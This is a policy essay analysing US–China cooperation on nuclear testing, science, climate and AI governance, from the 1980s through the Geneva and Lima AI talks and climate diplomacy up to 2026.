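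A private project in 1986 had more effect on policy. The Reagan administration opposed a complete ban on nuclear tests, arguing in part that nobody could verify one. In May the Natural Resources Defense Council, an American environmental group, agreed with the Soviet Academy of Sciences to place seismometers near each country's main test site. By July American seismologists were taking measurements near the Soviet site in Kazakhstan. When Soviet tests resumed in February 1987, Moscow made the Americans switch off their instruments during explosions. But in 1988 the two governments ran an official experiment in which each measured a nuclear explosion at the other's site.

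The seismologists showed that inspection was practical before their own government accepted it. They could do so only because Gorbachev was already looking for ways to make his test moratorium credible, and Evgeny Velikhov, the physicist who arranged the project on the Soviet side, advised him. The project probably helped speed up a thaw that had other causes.

The US–China science agreement provides a longer test. President Jimmy Carter and the Chinese leader Deng Xiaoping signed it in January 1979, weeks after their countries opened diplomatic relations. The two governments used it to support work on health, energy, agriculture and the environment. In the 1990s, American and Chinese researchers followed about 250,000 Chinese women and showed that folic acid pills prevent serious birth defects of the brain and spine.

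The two governments renewed the agreement roughly every five years until 2023, then extended it for six months at a time and let it lapse in August 2024. That December they signed a new five-year version. It covers only basic research between government agencies, excludes sensitive technologies such as AI, and adds rules on researchers' safety and access to data. Four decades of joint research had not stopped relations from deteriorating, and the agreement shrank as relations declined. Relations might have been worse without it, but nobody can test that. That the agreement was renewed at all is better evidence for compartmentalization than for spillover.

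### Track 2 talks on AI

Most unofficial contact between American and Chinese AI experts takes place in Track 2 talks, where participants do not speak for their governments. Kimmel's *How Trump and Xi Can Do AI Safety* cites a count of 12 such dialogues between China and the West.

The Brookings Institution and Tsinghua University have run a dialogue on AI and national security since October 2019. Chris Meserole, who helped start it, described its methods in Brookings' *How Will Artificial Intelligence Impact Security Relations* (2025). Before the early meetings, each side wrote down how it thought AI systems could fail. Meserole reasoned that a government that believes its rival does not understand these dangers will expect that rival to rush, and may cut corners on safety itself. Later the experts played war games in mixed teams, with scenarios that did not reveal which country had caused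 an accident. They published nothing for the first few years, and in August 2024 they released a joint glossary of AI terms.

Xiao Qian, a Tsinghua participant, said that the experts had built trust among themselves, but that new sanctions made the talks harder and tension between the governments had limited their progress. R. David Edelman, an American participant, makes the smaller claim in Brookings' *From Geneva* (2026) that the dialogue rests on mutual interest, not mutual trust. That would explain how it survived seven bad years without improving the wider relationship.

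Colin Kahl, who led the American delegation to the talks, noted with pride that the experts had agreed on human control of nuclear launch decisions before Biden and Xi endorsed the principle in November 2024. This sequence fits Adler's account of how expert ideas spread, but it does not show that the experts caused the endorsement. The United States had already adopted the policy publicly in 2022, so any influence was more likely on the Chinese side. The leaders also influenced the experts, who built on the presidents' statement in a later round, according to Tsinghua CISS's *The 13th China–U.S. Dialogue on Artificial Intelligence and International Security Successfully Held*.

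The International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS) bring together senior scientists, including Yoshua Bengio of Canada and Andrew Yao of China, both winners of the Turing Award, the highest prize in computer science. The group first met in Oxford in October 2023 and issued statements at four later meetings. The table draws on *Scientists Call For International Cooperation on AI Red Lines* (2024), IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on AI Safety as a Global Public Good* (2024), Concordia AI's *Special Edition* (2025) and Tsinghua University's *Tsinghua experts and global AI leaders sign the IDAIS London Declaration* (2026).

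| Meeting | Main requests |
|---|---|
| Beijing, March 2024 | Red lines that AI development should not cross |
| Venice, September 2024 | Emergency preparedness, safety assurances from developers, and independent research on verification |
| Shanghai, July 2025 | Safety assurances, red lines that others can verify, and research on AI that is safe by design |
| London, April 2026 | Joint efforts by states to prevent AI-enabled cyberattacks and biological misuse |

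The group has had access to officials. Around the time of the Shanghai meeting, Yao and Geoffrey Hinton, another leading member, met Chen Jining, who sits on the Communist Party's 24-member Politburo. Hinton also met a vice minister of science and technology. Concordia AI, whose chief executive signed the Shanghai statement, thinks Hinton probably raised the risk of losing control of AI, but the official accounts do not specify which risks they discussed. Chinese leaders also get advice from people closer to them. The scientist Zheng Nanning briefed the Politburo in April 2025, and in July he warned publicly that AI able to train itself might escape human control.

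Expert opinion in the two countries has moved closer together. Shanghai AI Lab developed its own tests for extreme risks, and Jack Clark, a cofounder of Anthropic, said the results resembled his company's, according to the Carnegie Endowment (2026). The governments moved more slowly, holding no official AI talks for two years after May 2024 (Xiao 2026), although the experts kept meeting. The announcement of new talks in May 2026 came soon after the alarm over Claude Mythos, and that alarm probably mattered more than the experts' statements. The experts may have had more influence on the agenda, since they had already discussed testing methods and incidents.

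Kimmel, a former American diplomat, asked seven former US officials and six people involved in Track 2 or AI safety work to rate 12 possible topics for government talks. Both groups thought the topics valuable, but the former officials gave only two of them a better than even chance of meaningful progress: nuclear risk, and the use of new models to fix weaknesses in open-source software. The other group was more hopeful about nearly every topic. The sample was small and drawn from Kimmel's personal contacts and referrals, so the poll is weak evidence, but it suggests that people who have negotiated with Beijing expect less spillover than people who talk to Chinese experts.

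### A habit of talking

*Before the first AI crisis* (Kelly, Mishra and Murphy, 2026), written in late September just after the summit between Trump and Xi, calls for Washington and Beijing to develop a habit of talking. This is a more modest hope than spillover, because the habit would be worthwhile if it helped officials handle one emergency, even if relations did not improve. For example, a Tsinghua expert quoted by Concordia AI warns that a government could mistake a malfunctioning AI system for a deliberate attack. Officials who already know each other and agree on what counts as an incident have a better chance of correcting that mistake in time.

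Godek and Elmgren, in *Establishing a U.S.-China AI Risk and Incident Dialogue*, propose a standing body that would agree on definitions, share information regularly, set up procedures for reporting incidents, and review past incidents. They model it partly on the Military Maritime Consultative Agreement of 1998, under which the two armed forces discuss safety at sea and in the air. They think such talks last if they are regular, narrow and useful to both sides.

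The same military relationship also shows that regular contact can help officials understand a warning but cannot make their leaders let them answer. Kimmel recounts that when a Chinese balloon crossed the United States in 2023, the American defense secretary tried to call his counterpart on a crisis line, and the Chinese military did not connect the call. The two armed forces had been meeting for some 25 years by then.

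### Talk as a substitute for action

Kimmel also considers the objection that both governments may want to "talk but do nothing". A dialogue gives them something to announce after a difficult summit, makes them look responsible and can delay binding rules. Kimmel replies that talks should start with risks that threaten both countries and move from sharing information to technical cooperation. That is sensible, but the two governments could share harmless information for years without going further. A better test is whether the talks lead either government to change how it handles a risk.

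R Street's *AI Dialogue with China* supports talks but warns that they could drift toward enforceable limits on American companies, just as earlier talks led to naval limits and the ban on biological weapons. People who want verified limits on AI would see those earlier agreements as successes.

Governments can also use talks to gather intelligence. In *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests*, Chow (2026) quotes Jeannette Chu, a former US export control attaché in Beijing, as saying that talks give Washington "visibility into where China is going" with AI, including its successes and failures. On this view, a dialogue is worth having even if it never produces an agreement or a thaw.

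Learning about each other can make both countries safer if it corrects exaggerated fears, as Meserole hoped the memos on AI failures would. But Chu also spoke of understanding China's vulnerabilities and how to exploit them, and Chinese officials will disclose less if they expect their disclosures to be used this way. Choosing suitable topics can reduce this problem. IAPS's *Topics for Track IIs* recommends safety methods that add little to a model's capabilities, such as ways to detect when an AI system is behaving dangerously.

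## US–China climate cooperation as a test, 2013 to 2026

Before they began to talk about AI, the United States and China tried to deal with climate change separately from their disputes. From 2013, the two largest emitters of greenhouse gases negotiated over climate while they quarreled about hacking, trade and the South China Sea. Their climate talks have since stopped three times, twice because Donald Trump became president and once because of Taiwan, which makes it possible to compare what China did about its emissions with and without the talks.

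### The announcement of November 2014

In June 2013 Presidents Barack Obama and Xi Jinping met at Sunnylands, an estate in California, and agreed to work on phasing down hydrofluorocarbons, cooling gases that trap far more heat than carbon dioxide (CO2). In February 2014 Todd Stern, the American climate envoy, called his Chinese counterpart, Xie Zhenhua, about a larger deal. John Kerry, then secretary of state, raised it with Chinese leaders a few days later and found them interested but not eager, according to the South China Morning Post's *How a deal was sealed*. In March Obama wrote to Xi about it in a letter that also covered North Korea and the South China Sea.

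The two presidents announced the result in Beijing on 12 November. In the *U.S.-China Joint Announcement on Climate Change* (2014), the United States said it intended to cut its emissions to 26 to 28 percent below their 2005 level by 2025. China said it intended its CO2 emissions to peak around 2030 and to get around 20 percent of its energy from non-fossil sources by that year. The White House's *U.S.-China Joint Announcement on Climate Change and Clean Energy Cooperation* pointed out that China had never before agreed to a peak. To meet the energy target, China would have to build 800 to 1,000 gigawatts of nuclear, wind, solar and other zero-emission capacity, close to the total generating capacity of the United States.

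These were parallel promises. The White House expected China's emissions to peak before 2030 because of its economic reforms and plans to reduce air pollution, so American officials believed China had its own reasons to keep its promise. The American promise was less secure because it relied on new rules for power plants, which the Supreme Court suspended in February 2016.

The announcement probably had its largest effect on other governments. They had been trying since 1995 to agree on something more specific than the UN climate convention of 1992, and the news surprised them because the negotiators had kept the US–China talks secret. In NewsChina's *Cooler Relations (II)*, Stern calls the announcement the most important step toward the Paris Agreement of December 2015, under which countries set their own targets and revise them every five years. More than 180 countries had put forward targets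 by the time the Paris conference met. Stern helped negotiate the announcement and may overrate it, but the order of events fits his account. The United States and China joined the agreement on 3 September 2016, according to the White House's *U.S.-China Climate Change Cooperation Outcomes* (2016).

Relations in these years were strained but not hostile. In May 2014, during the secret climate talks, the US Justice Department indicted five Chinese military officers for hacking American companies. The Council on Foreign Relations' *Indictment of PLA officers* (2014) describes this as the most direct confrontation over Chinese state-backed hacking up to then. The Lowy Institute noted at the time that ties were already tense because of Chinese behavior in the East and South China Seas. China responded to the indictment by suspending the two countries' working group on cybersecurity, according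 to its Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *China Reacts Strongly to US Announcement of Indictment Against Chinese Personnel* (2014), but it kept negotiating on climate. The two countries also joined the Paris Agreement less than two months after an international tribunal rejected most of China's claims in the South China Sea.

In 2014, China retaliated on the subject in dispute but did not interrupt climate cooperation. This is good evidence that the two governments could cooperate on climate without first settling their other disputes. It is weaker evidence that they could do so in a truly hostile relationship, because the presidents were still meeting regularly and Washington had not yet begun its tariff war or its broad controls on chips.

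Xi made his next major climate promise in September 2020, when US–China relations were at their lowest in decades. He changed China's target from an emissions peak "around" 2030 to one "before" 2030, and added a goal of carbon neutrality before 2060. Trump had announced in 2017 that the United States would leave the Paris Agreement, and the exit took effect in November 2020. Pressure from European leaders to do more may have influenced Xi, but the Trump administration was not pressing him.

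### Kerry's standalone issue and Wang's oasis

President Joe Biden rejoined the Paris Agreement soon after taking office in January 2021 and made Kerry his climate envoy. On 27 January a reporter asked Kerry how he would get China to negotiate when relations were so tense. Kerry called climate "a critical standalone issue" and said it was urgent to "find a way to compartmentalize", according to the White House transcript (2021). He added that the United States would never trade its complaints about intellectual property, market access or the South China Sea for anything to do with climate.

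That assurance was for Americans who feared that Kerry would go easy on China to get a climate deal. It also meant that Beijing could expect nothing in return for cooperating. Chinese foreign ministry spokesman Zhao Lijian soon replied that cooperation in specific areas was not like a flower that can bloom in a greenhouse in winter, according to the Washington Examiner's *Kerry bets on setting aside confrontation with China to combat climate change*.

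Wang Yi, the foreign minister, developed the argument on 1 September in a video call with Kerry, who was in Tianjin for climate talks. The ministry's account appears in China Daily's *Wang Yi Meets with U.S. Special Presidential Envoy for Climate John Kerry* (2021). Wang said the Americans wanted climate cooperation to be an "oasis", but an oasis surrounded by deserts would sooner or later become desert too. He said climate cooperation "cannot be divorced from the overall situation of China-U.S. relations". He wanted the United States to stop treating China as a threat and to act on two lists of demands that China had presented in July.

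Wang phrased this as a forecast, much as Nixon had with Dobrynin in 1969, but Wang's government could make it come true by stopping the talks. By saying in public how urgently the United States wanted climate cooperation, Kerry had also shown Beijing that withholding it might hurt the United States.

American policy did not keep climate wholly separate either. At the same January briefing, Gina McCarthy, Biden's domestic climate adviser, said that clean-energy equipment had to come from American factories. China made most of the world's solar panels, so the two governments were competing over an industry whose products they needed to cut emissions.

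### Glasgow, the break and Sunnylands

Ten weeks after Wang's warning, Kerry and Xie surprised the UN climate conference in Glasgow with a new agreement. In the *U.S.-China Joint Glasgow Declaration on Enhancing Climate Action in the 2020s* (2021), the two countries said they would set up a working group that met regularly and announce new national targets for 2035 in 2025. China also intended to produce a national plan on methane before the next year's conference. Methane, which escapes from coal mines, gas wells, farms and landfills, warms the planet much faster than CO2 but stays in the air for far less time.

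Days earlier, Biden had blamed Xi's absence from Glasgow for the lack of progress there. Thom Woodroofe, a specialist in US–China climate talks, told The Philadelphia Inquirer (2021) that the declaration was not a "gamechanger" like the 2014 deal, but was in many ways as large a step given the state of relations. The declaration is fair evidence that the two countries can make parallel promises without first improving relations, and it shows that Wang had not yet acted on his own argument.

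He did so the next year. In August 2022, after Nancy Pelosi, the speaker of the US House of Representatives, visited Taiwan, China suspended climate talks and several other channels. Biden and Xi agreed in Bali that November to resume the talks, but Bland's *Decentering the U.S.-China Relationship in the Climate Agenda* dates the end of the freeze to Kerry's visit to Beijing in July 2023. CSIS's *Assessing Special Envoy Kerry’s Visit to China* notes that Xi did not receive Kerry. Carbon Brief's *China Briefing 27 July 2023* reports that Xi said in a speech during the visit that the pace of China's climate policy "should and must be determined by ourselves".

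China protected the climate talks in 2014 but suspended them in 2022 because Taiwan matters more to Beijing than an indictment of five officers, and because the Obama administration had not publicly singled out climate as the one area it wanted to keep safe. Suspending the talks was also easy, since it did not require China to change anything it was doing at home.

Kerry and Xie met again at Sunnylands from 4 to 7 November 2023. Their joint text, *Sunnylands Statement on Enhancing Cooperation to Address the Climate Crisis* (Kerry and Xie, 2023), appeared on 14 November, the day before Biden and Xi held a summit near San Francisco. On methane, the two countries agreed to

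- carry out their national plans and start technical work together immediately;
- develop methane actions or targets to include in their national climate plans for 2035;
- hold a summit on methane and other non-CO2 gases with the United Arab Emirates at that year's UN conference.

The two countries also agreed that their 2035 plans would cover the whole economy and all greenhouse gases. This was new for China, whose main targets had dealt with CO2.

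Much of the rest of the Sunnylands statement restarted work that had stalled. The two governments had announced their working group in Glasgow but did not decide to put it into operation until Sunnylands, two years later. China had published its methane plan a few days before the statement, about a year late and without an overall target for cutting emissions. Stern later said that China had not moved enough on methane. The break in cooperation is probably not the only reason, because much of China's methane comes from coal mines that it wanted to keep running.

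The announcements of 2014, 2021 and 2023 all came at a summit between the two presidents or in the week before one. This timing fits the claim that better relations help. But presidents also want something to announce when they meet, and climate was one of the few subjects their officials could agree on.

### The American withdrawal and the thaw of 2026

Trump returned to office in January 2025 and gave notice a week later that the United States would leave the Paris Agreement again. The withdrawal took effect on 27 January 2026, according to the United Nations' *United States of America* (2025). He then gave notice of withdrawal from the 1992 climate convention, which he had not done in his first term. That withdrawal takes effect on 27 February 2027, according to a second UN notice, also titled *United States of America* (2026).

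An election can end an agreement that has survived hostility between the two countries. This time the United States withdrew, and the disputes over Taiwan and chips were not the cause. Trump calls climate change a hoax, and Stern expected national cooperation to end because Trump would have no interest in it.

China still kept part of the Sunnylands bargain after the United States had left it. In September 2025 Xi promised to cut China's net greenhouse gas emissions by 7 to 10 percent from their peak by 2035. The pledge covers the whole economy and all greenhouse gases, as Kerry and Xie had agreed, although many analysts thought the cut too small for the Paris temperature goals.

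Relations between the two presidents were much warmer by November 2026, but climate cooperation did not return. While Xi hosted Trump and other leaders in Shenzhen, the UN climate conference was meeting in Antalya, Turkey. China made clear there that it did not want to take over as climate leader, according to AsiaOne's *Why China is unwilling to be the world's next climate leader* (2026). It sent Vice-President Han Zheng to the leaders' session, according to Carbon Brief's *China Briefing 12 November 2026* (2026), and afterwards expressed "disappointment" with the outcome, according to Carbon Brief's *China Briefing 26 November 2026* (2026). In the same weeks, China, Russia and the United States agreed to increase oil supplies and hold a dialogue on nuclear risks, according to ABC News' *China and Russia say they and US agree on UN reforms* (2026).

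This is a clear counterexample to the claim that a thaw is sufficient. The two presidents were on good terms and their governments had years of climate agreements to build on, but one president did not want to cooperate on climate.

### Whether the breaks changed China's emissions

If China's climate policy depended on talks with Washington, its emissions should have grown faster or its clean-energy construction should have slowed when the talks stopped. Most figures below come from Lauri Myllyvirta of the Centre for Research on Energy and Clean Air, in *China’s CO2 emissions see first quarterly fall since post-lockdown surge* (2021), *China’s CO2 emissions have now been ‘flat or falling’ for 21 months* (2026) and *China’s quarterly CO2 falls 3% in largest drop since Covid* (2026). The 2024 figure is from HuffPost's *China's CO2 Emissions Haven't Risen For 18 Months, Analysis Finds*.

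| Period | Cooperation with the United States | China's CO2 emissions, compared with a year earlier |
|---|---|---|
| January–June 2021 | Talks active | Up about 9 percent |
| July–September 2021 | Talks active | Down about 0.5 percent |
| 2024 | Talks active | Up 0.8 percent |
| 2025 | United States leaving the Paris Agreement | Down 0.3 percent |
| January–September 2026 | United States outside the agreement for nearly the whole period | Down about 0.5 percent |

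China's emissions jumped in early 2021 because of the recovery after the first Covid lockdowns, and their later fall came mostly from Chinese investment in clean energy. In 2025 the country's solar, wind and nuclear plants generated about 530 terawatt-hours more than the year before, while electricity demand grew by 520 terawatt-hours. So although emissions grew fastest while the two sides were talking and fell after the United States had left, the timing doesn't show that talks raise emissions.

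The effect of the 2022–23 freeze is harder to judge, because it overlapped with more lockdowns and then with the reopening of the economy, when emissions rose by about 5 percent. China also issued more permits for coal plants in 2022 than in any year since 2015. CSIS attributes China's reliance on coal to a determination to avoid blackouts, a motive unrelated to Pelosi's visit to Taiwan or Kerry's diplomacy. China's record additions of clean energy began in 2023, while the talks were still frozen.

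China has also passed one of its 2014 targets early. Non-fossil sources supplied about 22 percent of its energy in 2025, more than the 20 percent it had promised for 2030. In October 2026, its energy agency announced that wind and solar capacity had exceeded 2,000 gigawatts. The United States missed its target for 2025.

Other things have plainly driven Chinese policy. Myllyvirta points to the boom's role in economic growth and investment, which gives officials a reason to continue it even when national targets would let them slow down. Luck also affects emissions. They rose 2 percent in the first quarter of 2026 because more wind and solar power went to waste (*China’s CO2 climbs 2% in early 2026*, Myllyvirta, 2026), and fell 1 percent in the second because the crisis in the Strait of Hormuz cut oil supplies (*China’s CO2 emissions fall in Q2 2026 due to plummeting oil use*, Myllyvirta,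 2026).

Cooperation seems to have made some difference, mostly to the targets other countries set before Paris and to methane, where China had less to gain by acting alone. China cut its carbon emissions per unit of economic output by only 12 percent between 2020 and 2025, short of the 18 percent in its own plan, and it is still building coal plants at a near-record rate. Steady American pressure might have produced a stricter 2035 target. That can't be tested, but the two countries were in active talks for most of the years in which the shortfall built up.

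### How far climate resembles AI

Climate is the most hopeful precedent for the idea that each country should take precautions on AI for its own reasons, as MacCarthy and Schonander recommend. A solar panel cuts emissions and also earns money for its manufacturer. Some AI safety work also benefits whoever does it. A bank will pay more for a model that criminals cannot easily trick, and a government that repairs weak software protects its own networks whatever its rival does. Delaying a powerful model for months of extra testing is different, because the developer bears the cost while foreign countries share the benefit. Verified limits on AI are therefore more like methane cuts than solar power, and the two countries achieved less on methane.

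Compliance is also much easier to check on climate than on AI. Myllyvirta can estimate China's emissions within weeks of the end of a quarter from figures on fuel, cement and trade. The estimates are not fully independent, because they rely heavily on official Chinese statistics, but to hide a large amount of emissions China would have to keep its false figures consistent with the records of many industries and trading partners. No government publishes comparable figures on the training of AI models. Other countries would also have years to discover cheating on climate and respond, because greenhouse gases build up over decades, but they might not have that long to respond to a secret breakthrough in AI.

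Climate and AI differ even more in their military stakes. A country gives up no weapons when it closes a coal plant, and running its cars on domestic electricity makes it less vulnerable to a naval blockade. China could therefore cut emissions whether or not the United States kept pace. Because AI has military uses, neither government can be as relaxed about limiting it. McCarthy's remarks about factories show that relative gains also mattered in climate policy, but there the two countries were competing for jobs and market share.

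AI cooperation has an advantage over climate cooperation because it needs fewer countries. Kerry put China at 30 percent of world emissions and the United States at about 15, so more than half came from other countries, and nearly 200 governments had to agree on the text in Paris. An AI agreement between Washington and Beijing would cover much more of the problem at first, though it would cover less as other countries built or downloaded similar models. It would also end if either country left, whereas the Paris Agreement survived the American withdrawal.

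The climate comparison fails most seriously because talks matter more in handling AI incidents. Climate talks were a means of cutting emissions, and China could build wind farms while it refused to take Kerry's calls. The year of silence delayed a methane plan and left a working group idle. An incident channel's only use is communication. If a Chinese or American AI system attacked foreign networks during a freeze like that of 2022–23, no domestic measure by either government could replace the warning it failed to send.

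## "Competition with guardrails" and "small yard, high fence", 2021 to 2024

John Kerry's attempt to keep climate apart from other disputes was part of a wider policy. President Joe Biden's administration wanted to compete hard with China, especially in technology, and still cooperate on dangers that threatened both countries. "Competition with guardrails" meant that the two governments would keep talking so that their rivalry did not turn into a war. "Small yard, high fence" meant that Washington would strictly control only a few technologies and leave ordinary trade alone. Keeping the controls narrow would also give China less reason to end cooperation elsewhere.

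### Guardrails

In a video meeting with Xi Jinping on 15 November 2021, Biden called for "common-sense guardrails" to keep competition from becoming conflict, and for open lines of communication, according to the White House's *Readout of President Biden's Virtual Meeting with President Xi Jinping* (2021). Asia Society's *ASPI Note*, an analysis of the meeting, said the next step would be to open channels between diplomats, armed forces and economic officials.

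A guardrail could be a telephone line between commanders, a regular meeting, or a set of rules for ships that pass close to each other, like the US–Soviet naval agreement of 1972. If Washington sold arms to Taiwan and China answered with a large military exercise, officers who could reach each other would be less likely to mistake the exercise for an invasion, and officials working on climate or health would go on meeting. China had an obvious interest in avoiding an accidental war, but less interest in cooperating through every dispute, because suspending cooperation was a way to put pressure on Washington.

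Jake Sullivan, Biden's national security adviser, presented the administration's National Security Strategy on 12 October 2022. He described great-power rivalry and shared dangers such as pandemics as "intertwined" and said the administration would deal with both at once (*Remarks by National Security Advisor Jake Sullivan*, 2022). He said the United States would work with China "not as a favor, and not in exchange for our principles", but because doing so served American interests. This ruled out linkage as a trade, in which Washington would make concessions in return for cooperation. The administration expected China to see that cooperation was worthwhile without them.

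### The yard and the fence

The phrase "small yard, high fence" goes back to Robert Gates, Barack Obama's first defense secretary, who wanted to remove many export controls. In *Remarks by Secretary Gates to the Business Executives for National Security* (2010), he complained that officials reviewed tens of thousands of applications to export to NATO and European Union countries and approved well over 95 percent of them. As a CIA official in the 1980s, he had found the government tracking technologies that anyone could buy at Radio Shack, an electronics chain. He wanted "higher walls" around "fewer, more critical items". The Arms Control Association's *Gates Outlines Export Control Overhaul* gives a common version of the slogan, "higher fences around fewer items".

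Samm Sacks, a specialist in Chinese technology policy at the think tank New America, credited Gates when she recommended a "small yard, high fence" policy to a House committee in May 2019. She had written about the idea with Lorand Laskai the year before. She opposed blanket bans and proposed three conditions for stricter control of a technology:

- it is essential to military technology, and not simply something that armed forces use or could use;
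- few experts outside the United States and like-minded countries understand it;
- the United States is truly ahead, and only countries with similar controls develop it.

In a speech of 16 September 2022, also published as *Remarks by National Security Advisor Jake Sullivan* (2022), Sullivan set a more ambitious goal for the "high fence". He said that Washington had previously used a "sliding scale" and tried to stay only a couple of generations ahead of its competitors, but now had to keep "as large of a lead as possible" in fields such as advanced logic and memory chips. He named computing, biotechnology and clean energy as the technologies that would matter most in the coming decade. He also thought the controls on Russia after its invasion of Ukraine had shown that export controls could impose costs on an adversary and gradually weaken its forces.

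Three weeks later the administration restricted sales to China of the most advanced chips, the tools for making them, and parts for supercomputers. Sullivan said in his October speech that think tanks had discussed the small yard for years and that the administration was now putting it into practice.

In April 2023, in *Remarks by National Security Advisor Jake Sullivan on Renewing American Economic Leadership*, Sullivan (2023) denied Beijing's charge that the controls were a "technology blockade". He said that they covered a "narrow slice of technology" that could tilt the military balance, and that trade between the two countries had reached a record the year before. He also conceded that managing competition responsibly "takes two willing parties".

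The September and April speeches are hard to reconcile. A rule against selling whatever could tilt the military balance has a limit, at least in principle, but keeping the largest possible lead requires Washington to keep adding controls whenever China finds a substitute or catches up. Chips are also hard to fit inside a small yard. The same processor can train a customer-service model or a model that plans air strikes, so a short list of forbidden chips can hold back a large part of an economy. It is doubtful that AI chips meet Sacks's first condition, although they come close to meeting the other two.

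The controls grew. In October 2023 Washington added chips that the American company Nvidia had designed to fall just within the first limits, and in December 2024 it added advanced memory chips and about 140 more companies. In *Goodbye to Small Yard, High Fence* (The New York Times, 2024), the analyst Geoffrey Gertz argued that the administration had tried to transform the contest over technology without upsetting the world economy, and was falling short of both aims. Asia Society's *Rethinking the Small Yard, High Fence* describes a yard widened to include AI, biotechnology and green technology, much as Sullivan's list of September 2022 had implied. Most trade with China continued throughout, so the yard was still small by value, but it contained the industries that both governments cared about most.

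### China's objections

Chinese officials had rejected the Biden administration's approach before Biden mentioned guardrails to Xi. The administration often said that its China policy would be competitive, collaborative or adversarial as each subject required. On 26 July 2021 Vice Foreign Minister Xie Feng told Wendy Sherman, the American deputy secretary of state, that the collaborative part was "just an expediency" and the competitive part a "narrative trap". He said Washington demanded cooperation when it wanted something and cut off supplies when it thought it had the advantage. "Do bad things and get good results. How is that ever possible?" he asked, according to the Chinese foreign ministry's *Xie Feng* (2021). Five weeks later Wang Yi applied the same objection to climate, warning Kerry that a climate oasis could not survive in a desert.

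In 2022 Secretary of State Antony Blinken said the United States did not want to block China's rise or start a new cold war. Wang Wenbin, a Chinese foreign ministry spokesman, replied that American conduct was not "responsible competition" but suppression, and that China would watch what Washington did, according to The Business Standard's *US urged to give up its obsession with containing China*.

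In March 2023, Xi accused US-led Western countries of "all-round containment, encirclement and suppression" (DW, *China warns US of potential for 'conflict and confrontation'*, 2023). The State Department denied the accusation. Fortune (2023) quoted the Chinese scholar Shi Yinhong as saying that Beijing judged the United States by its recent arms sales to Taiwan and its additions to export blacklists.

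The new foreign minister, Qin Gang, then made the fullest attack on guardrails. In *Foreign Minister Qin Gang Meets the Press*, Qin (2023) compared the United States to a runner who keeps trying to trip a rival instead of running faster. In his view, talk of guardrails really meant that China "should not respond in words or action when slandered or attacked". He added that no guardrail could prevent a crash if Washington kept speeding down the wrong road.

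Qin's objection is weak against crisis lines. A telephone call between commanders doesn't stop China from retaliating against a chip rule, and it protects Chinese crews as well as American ones. His objection is stronger against the wider doctrine. The United States was the country adding controls, so an understanding that neither side would let disputes spread left it free to act while China was expected to limit its response. A government that trusts guardrails to prevent a war may also provoke its rival more freely.

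Chinese officials also used the word "guardrails". Qin Gang called the joint communiqués on Taiwan the "genuine guardrails" of peace in the Taiwan Strait. In Lima in November 2024, Xi listed four "red lines" that the United States must not challenge: Taiwan, democracy and human rights, China's political system, and its right to development. He called them the most important guardrails of the relationship, according to the Chinese Foreign Ministry's *President Xi Jinping Meets with U.S. President Joe Biden in Lima* (2024). Washington meant its guardrails to make conflict over such subjects less dangerous, whereas Xi's would require it to stop contesting them, and the right to development could even cover access to chips.

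By then, however, the two governments had agreed on some of the American language. The same Chinese account lists seven shared principles, including open lines of communication and "responsibly managing competitive aspects of the relationship". China had accepted that competition existed and needed managing, but not that Washington could decide which subjects to exempt from it.

### Woodside, November 2023

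On 15 November 2023, Biden and Xi met in Woodside, California, for the first time in a year. In *Biden, Xi meeting yields new cooperation*, Chalfant (2023) reported that they agreed to curb fentanyl, restore communication between their armed forces, and begin expert discussions on AI risk. China had suspended most of the military channels in August 2022. The summit went ahead even though Washington had widened its chip controls four weeks earlier.

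The White House announced that the two leaders had affirmed the need to address the risks of advanced AI through government talks. Xinhua's *Xi, Biden agree to establish China-U.S. gov't talks on AI* (2023) reported the agreement to set up talks but did not mention risk or safety. The Carnegie Endowment called the result "modest" and noted that neither the form nor the content of the talks was clear. The agreement belongs at the bottom of the scale of cooperation, since the leaders had only promised to talk.

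### Geneva, May 2024

The talks took place six months later, on 14 May 2024. Tarun Chhabra of the National Security Council and Seth Center of the State Department led the American side. Yang Tao, head of the foreign ministry's department for North America and Oceania, led the Chinese side, according to Global Times' *China, US engage in in-depth, professional and constructive exchanges on AI* (2024).

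American officials wanted to discuss the most serious risks and find out whether some rules could be "embraced by all countries", as one of them said in CNBC Africa's *US, China meet in Geneva to discuss AI risks*. That report also mentioned an American plan to keep China and Russia from getting the most advanced American AI models. The plan gave Chinese officials another reason to make Xie's complaint that Washington asked for cooperation while cutting off supplies.

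According to PBS's *In first AI dialogue, US cites misuse of AI by China*, the Americans complained in the meeting about China's "misuse of AI" and the Chinese protested against "restrictions and pressure". Both governments called the exchange constructive. Geopolitechs' *China's readout*, which translates the Chinese statement, found very limited consensus and no concrete result. The governments had not agreed on an incident channel or an exchange of testing methods.

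No second round of talks followed. The delegations were less lopsided than MacCarthy and Schonander suggest when they blame a mismatch between American technical experts and Chinese foreign-policy officials. Watson (2024), in *Statement from NSC Spokesperson Adrienne Watson on the U.S.-PRC Talks on AI*, listed China's science ministry, industry ministry and internet regulator among the participants, along with diplomats and a Communist Party foreign-policy office. The American team included the Commerce Department, which runs the export controls. China had sent agencies that knew the technology, but a diplomat responsible for relations with the United States led them.

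The disagreement over the agenda was harder to fix than the choice of delegates, whom either government could have replaced within a few weeks. Beijing wanted to discuss the controls, and the administration's doctrine depended on keeping them out of such talks. The American election probably also mattered. Donald Trump had won it by the time Biden and Xi next met, and The Diplomat's *Biden, Xi Reflect on Evolutions in China-US Relations in Their Final Meeting* (2024) observed that initiatives begun under an outgoing president have little value.

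### Lima, November 2024

At that meeting, in Lima on 16 November 2024, Biden and Xi agreed that humans, not AI, should decide whether to use nuclear weapons, according to the White House's *Readout of President Joe Biden's Meeting with President Xi Jinping* (2024). The Chinese foreign ministry published the commitment in almost the same words. Both governments also called for prudence in developing military AI. The Chinese side included this call in a spokesperson's summary, *An Overview of the Meeting Between Chinese and US Presidents in Lima* (2024). The matching text was a small advance on Woodside, where the two governments' accounts of AI had differed.

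The Lima statement was a parallel promise, which is higher on the scale than talks or an incident channel. The governments reached it without having set up a channel or exchanged any testing methods, because a promise that changes nobody's plans can be easier to agree on than an arrangement that changes them. The sentence on nuclear weapons covers only the decision to use them. Either country could still let software interpret radar signals or recommend a response, and a leader with a few minutes to decide might simply accept its recommendation.

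### How much credit the doctrines deserve

Supporters of the doctrines can say that they worked. The United States gave up none of its chip controls for the Lima statement and announced another round 16 days after the summit. *Remarks by President Biden and President Xi Jinping* (Biden and Xi, 2024) shows that Xi condemned "small yard, high fences" at the start of the meeting. He still went on to endorse the sentence on nuclear weapons, even though China had suspended arms control talks that July over Taiwan. Despite what Xie and Wang had said, Beijing was willing to cooperate on one subject while the larger quarrel continued.

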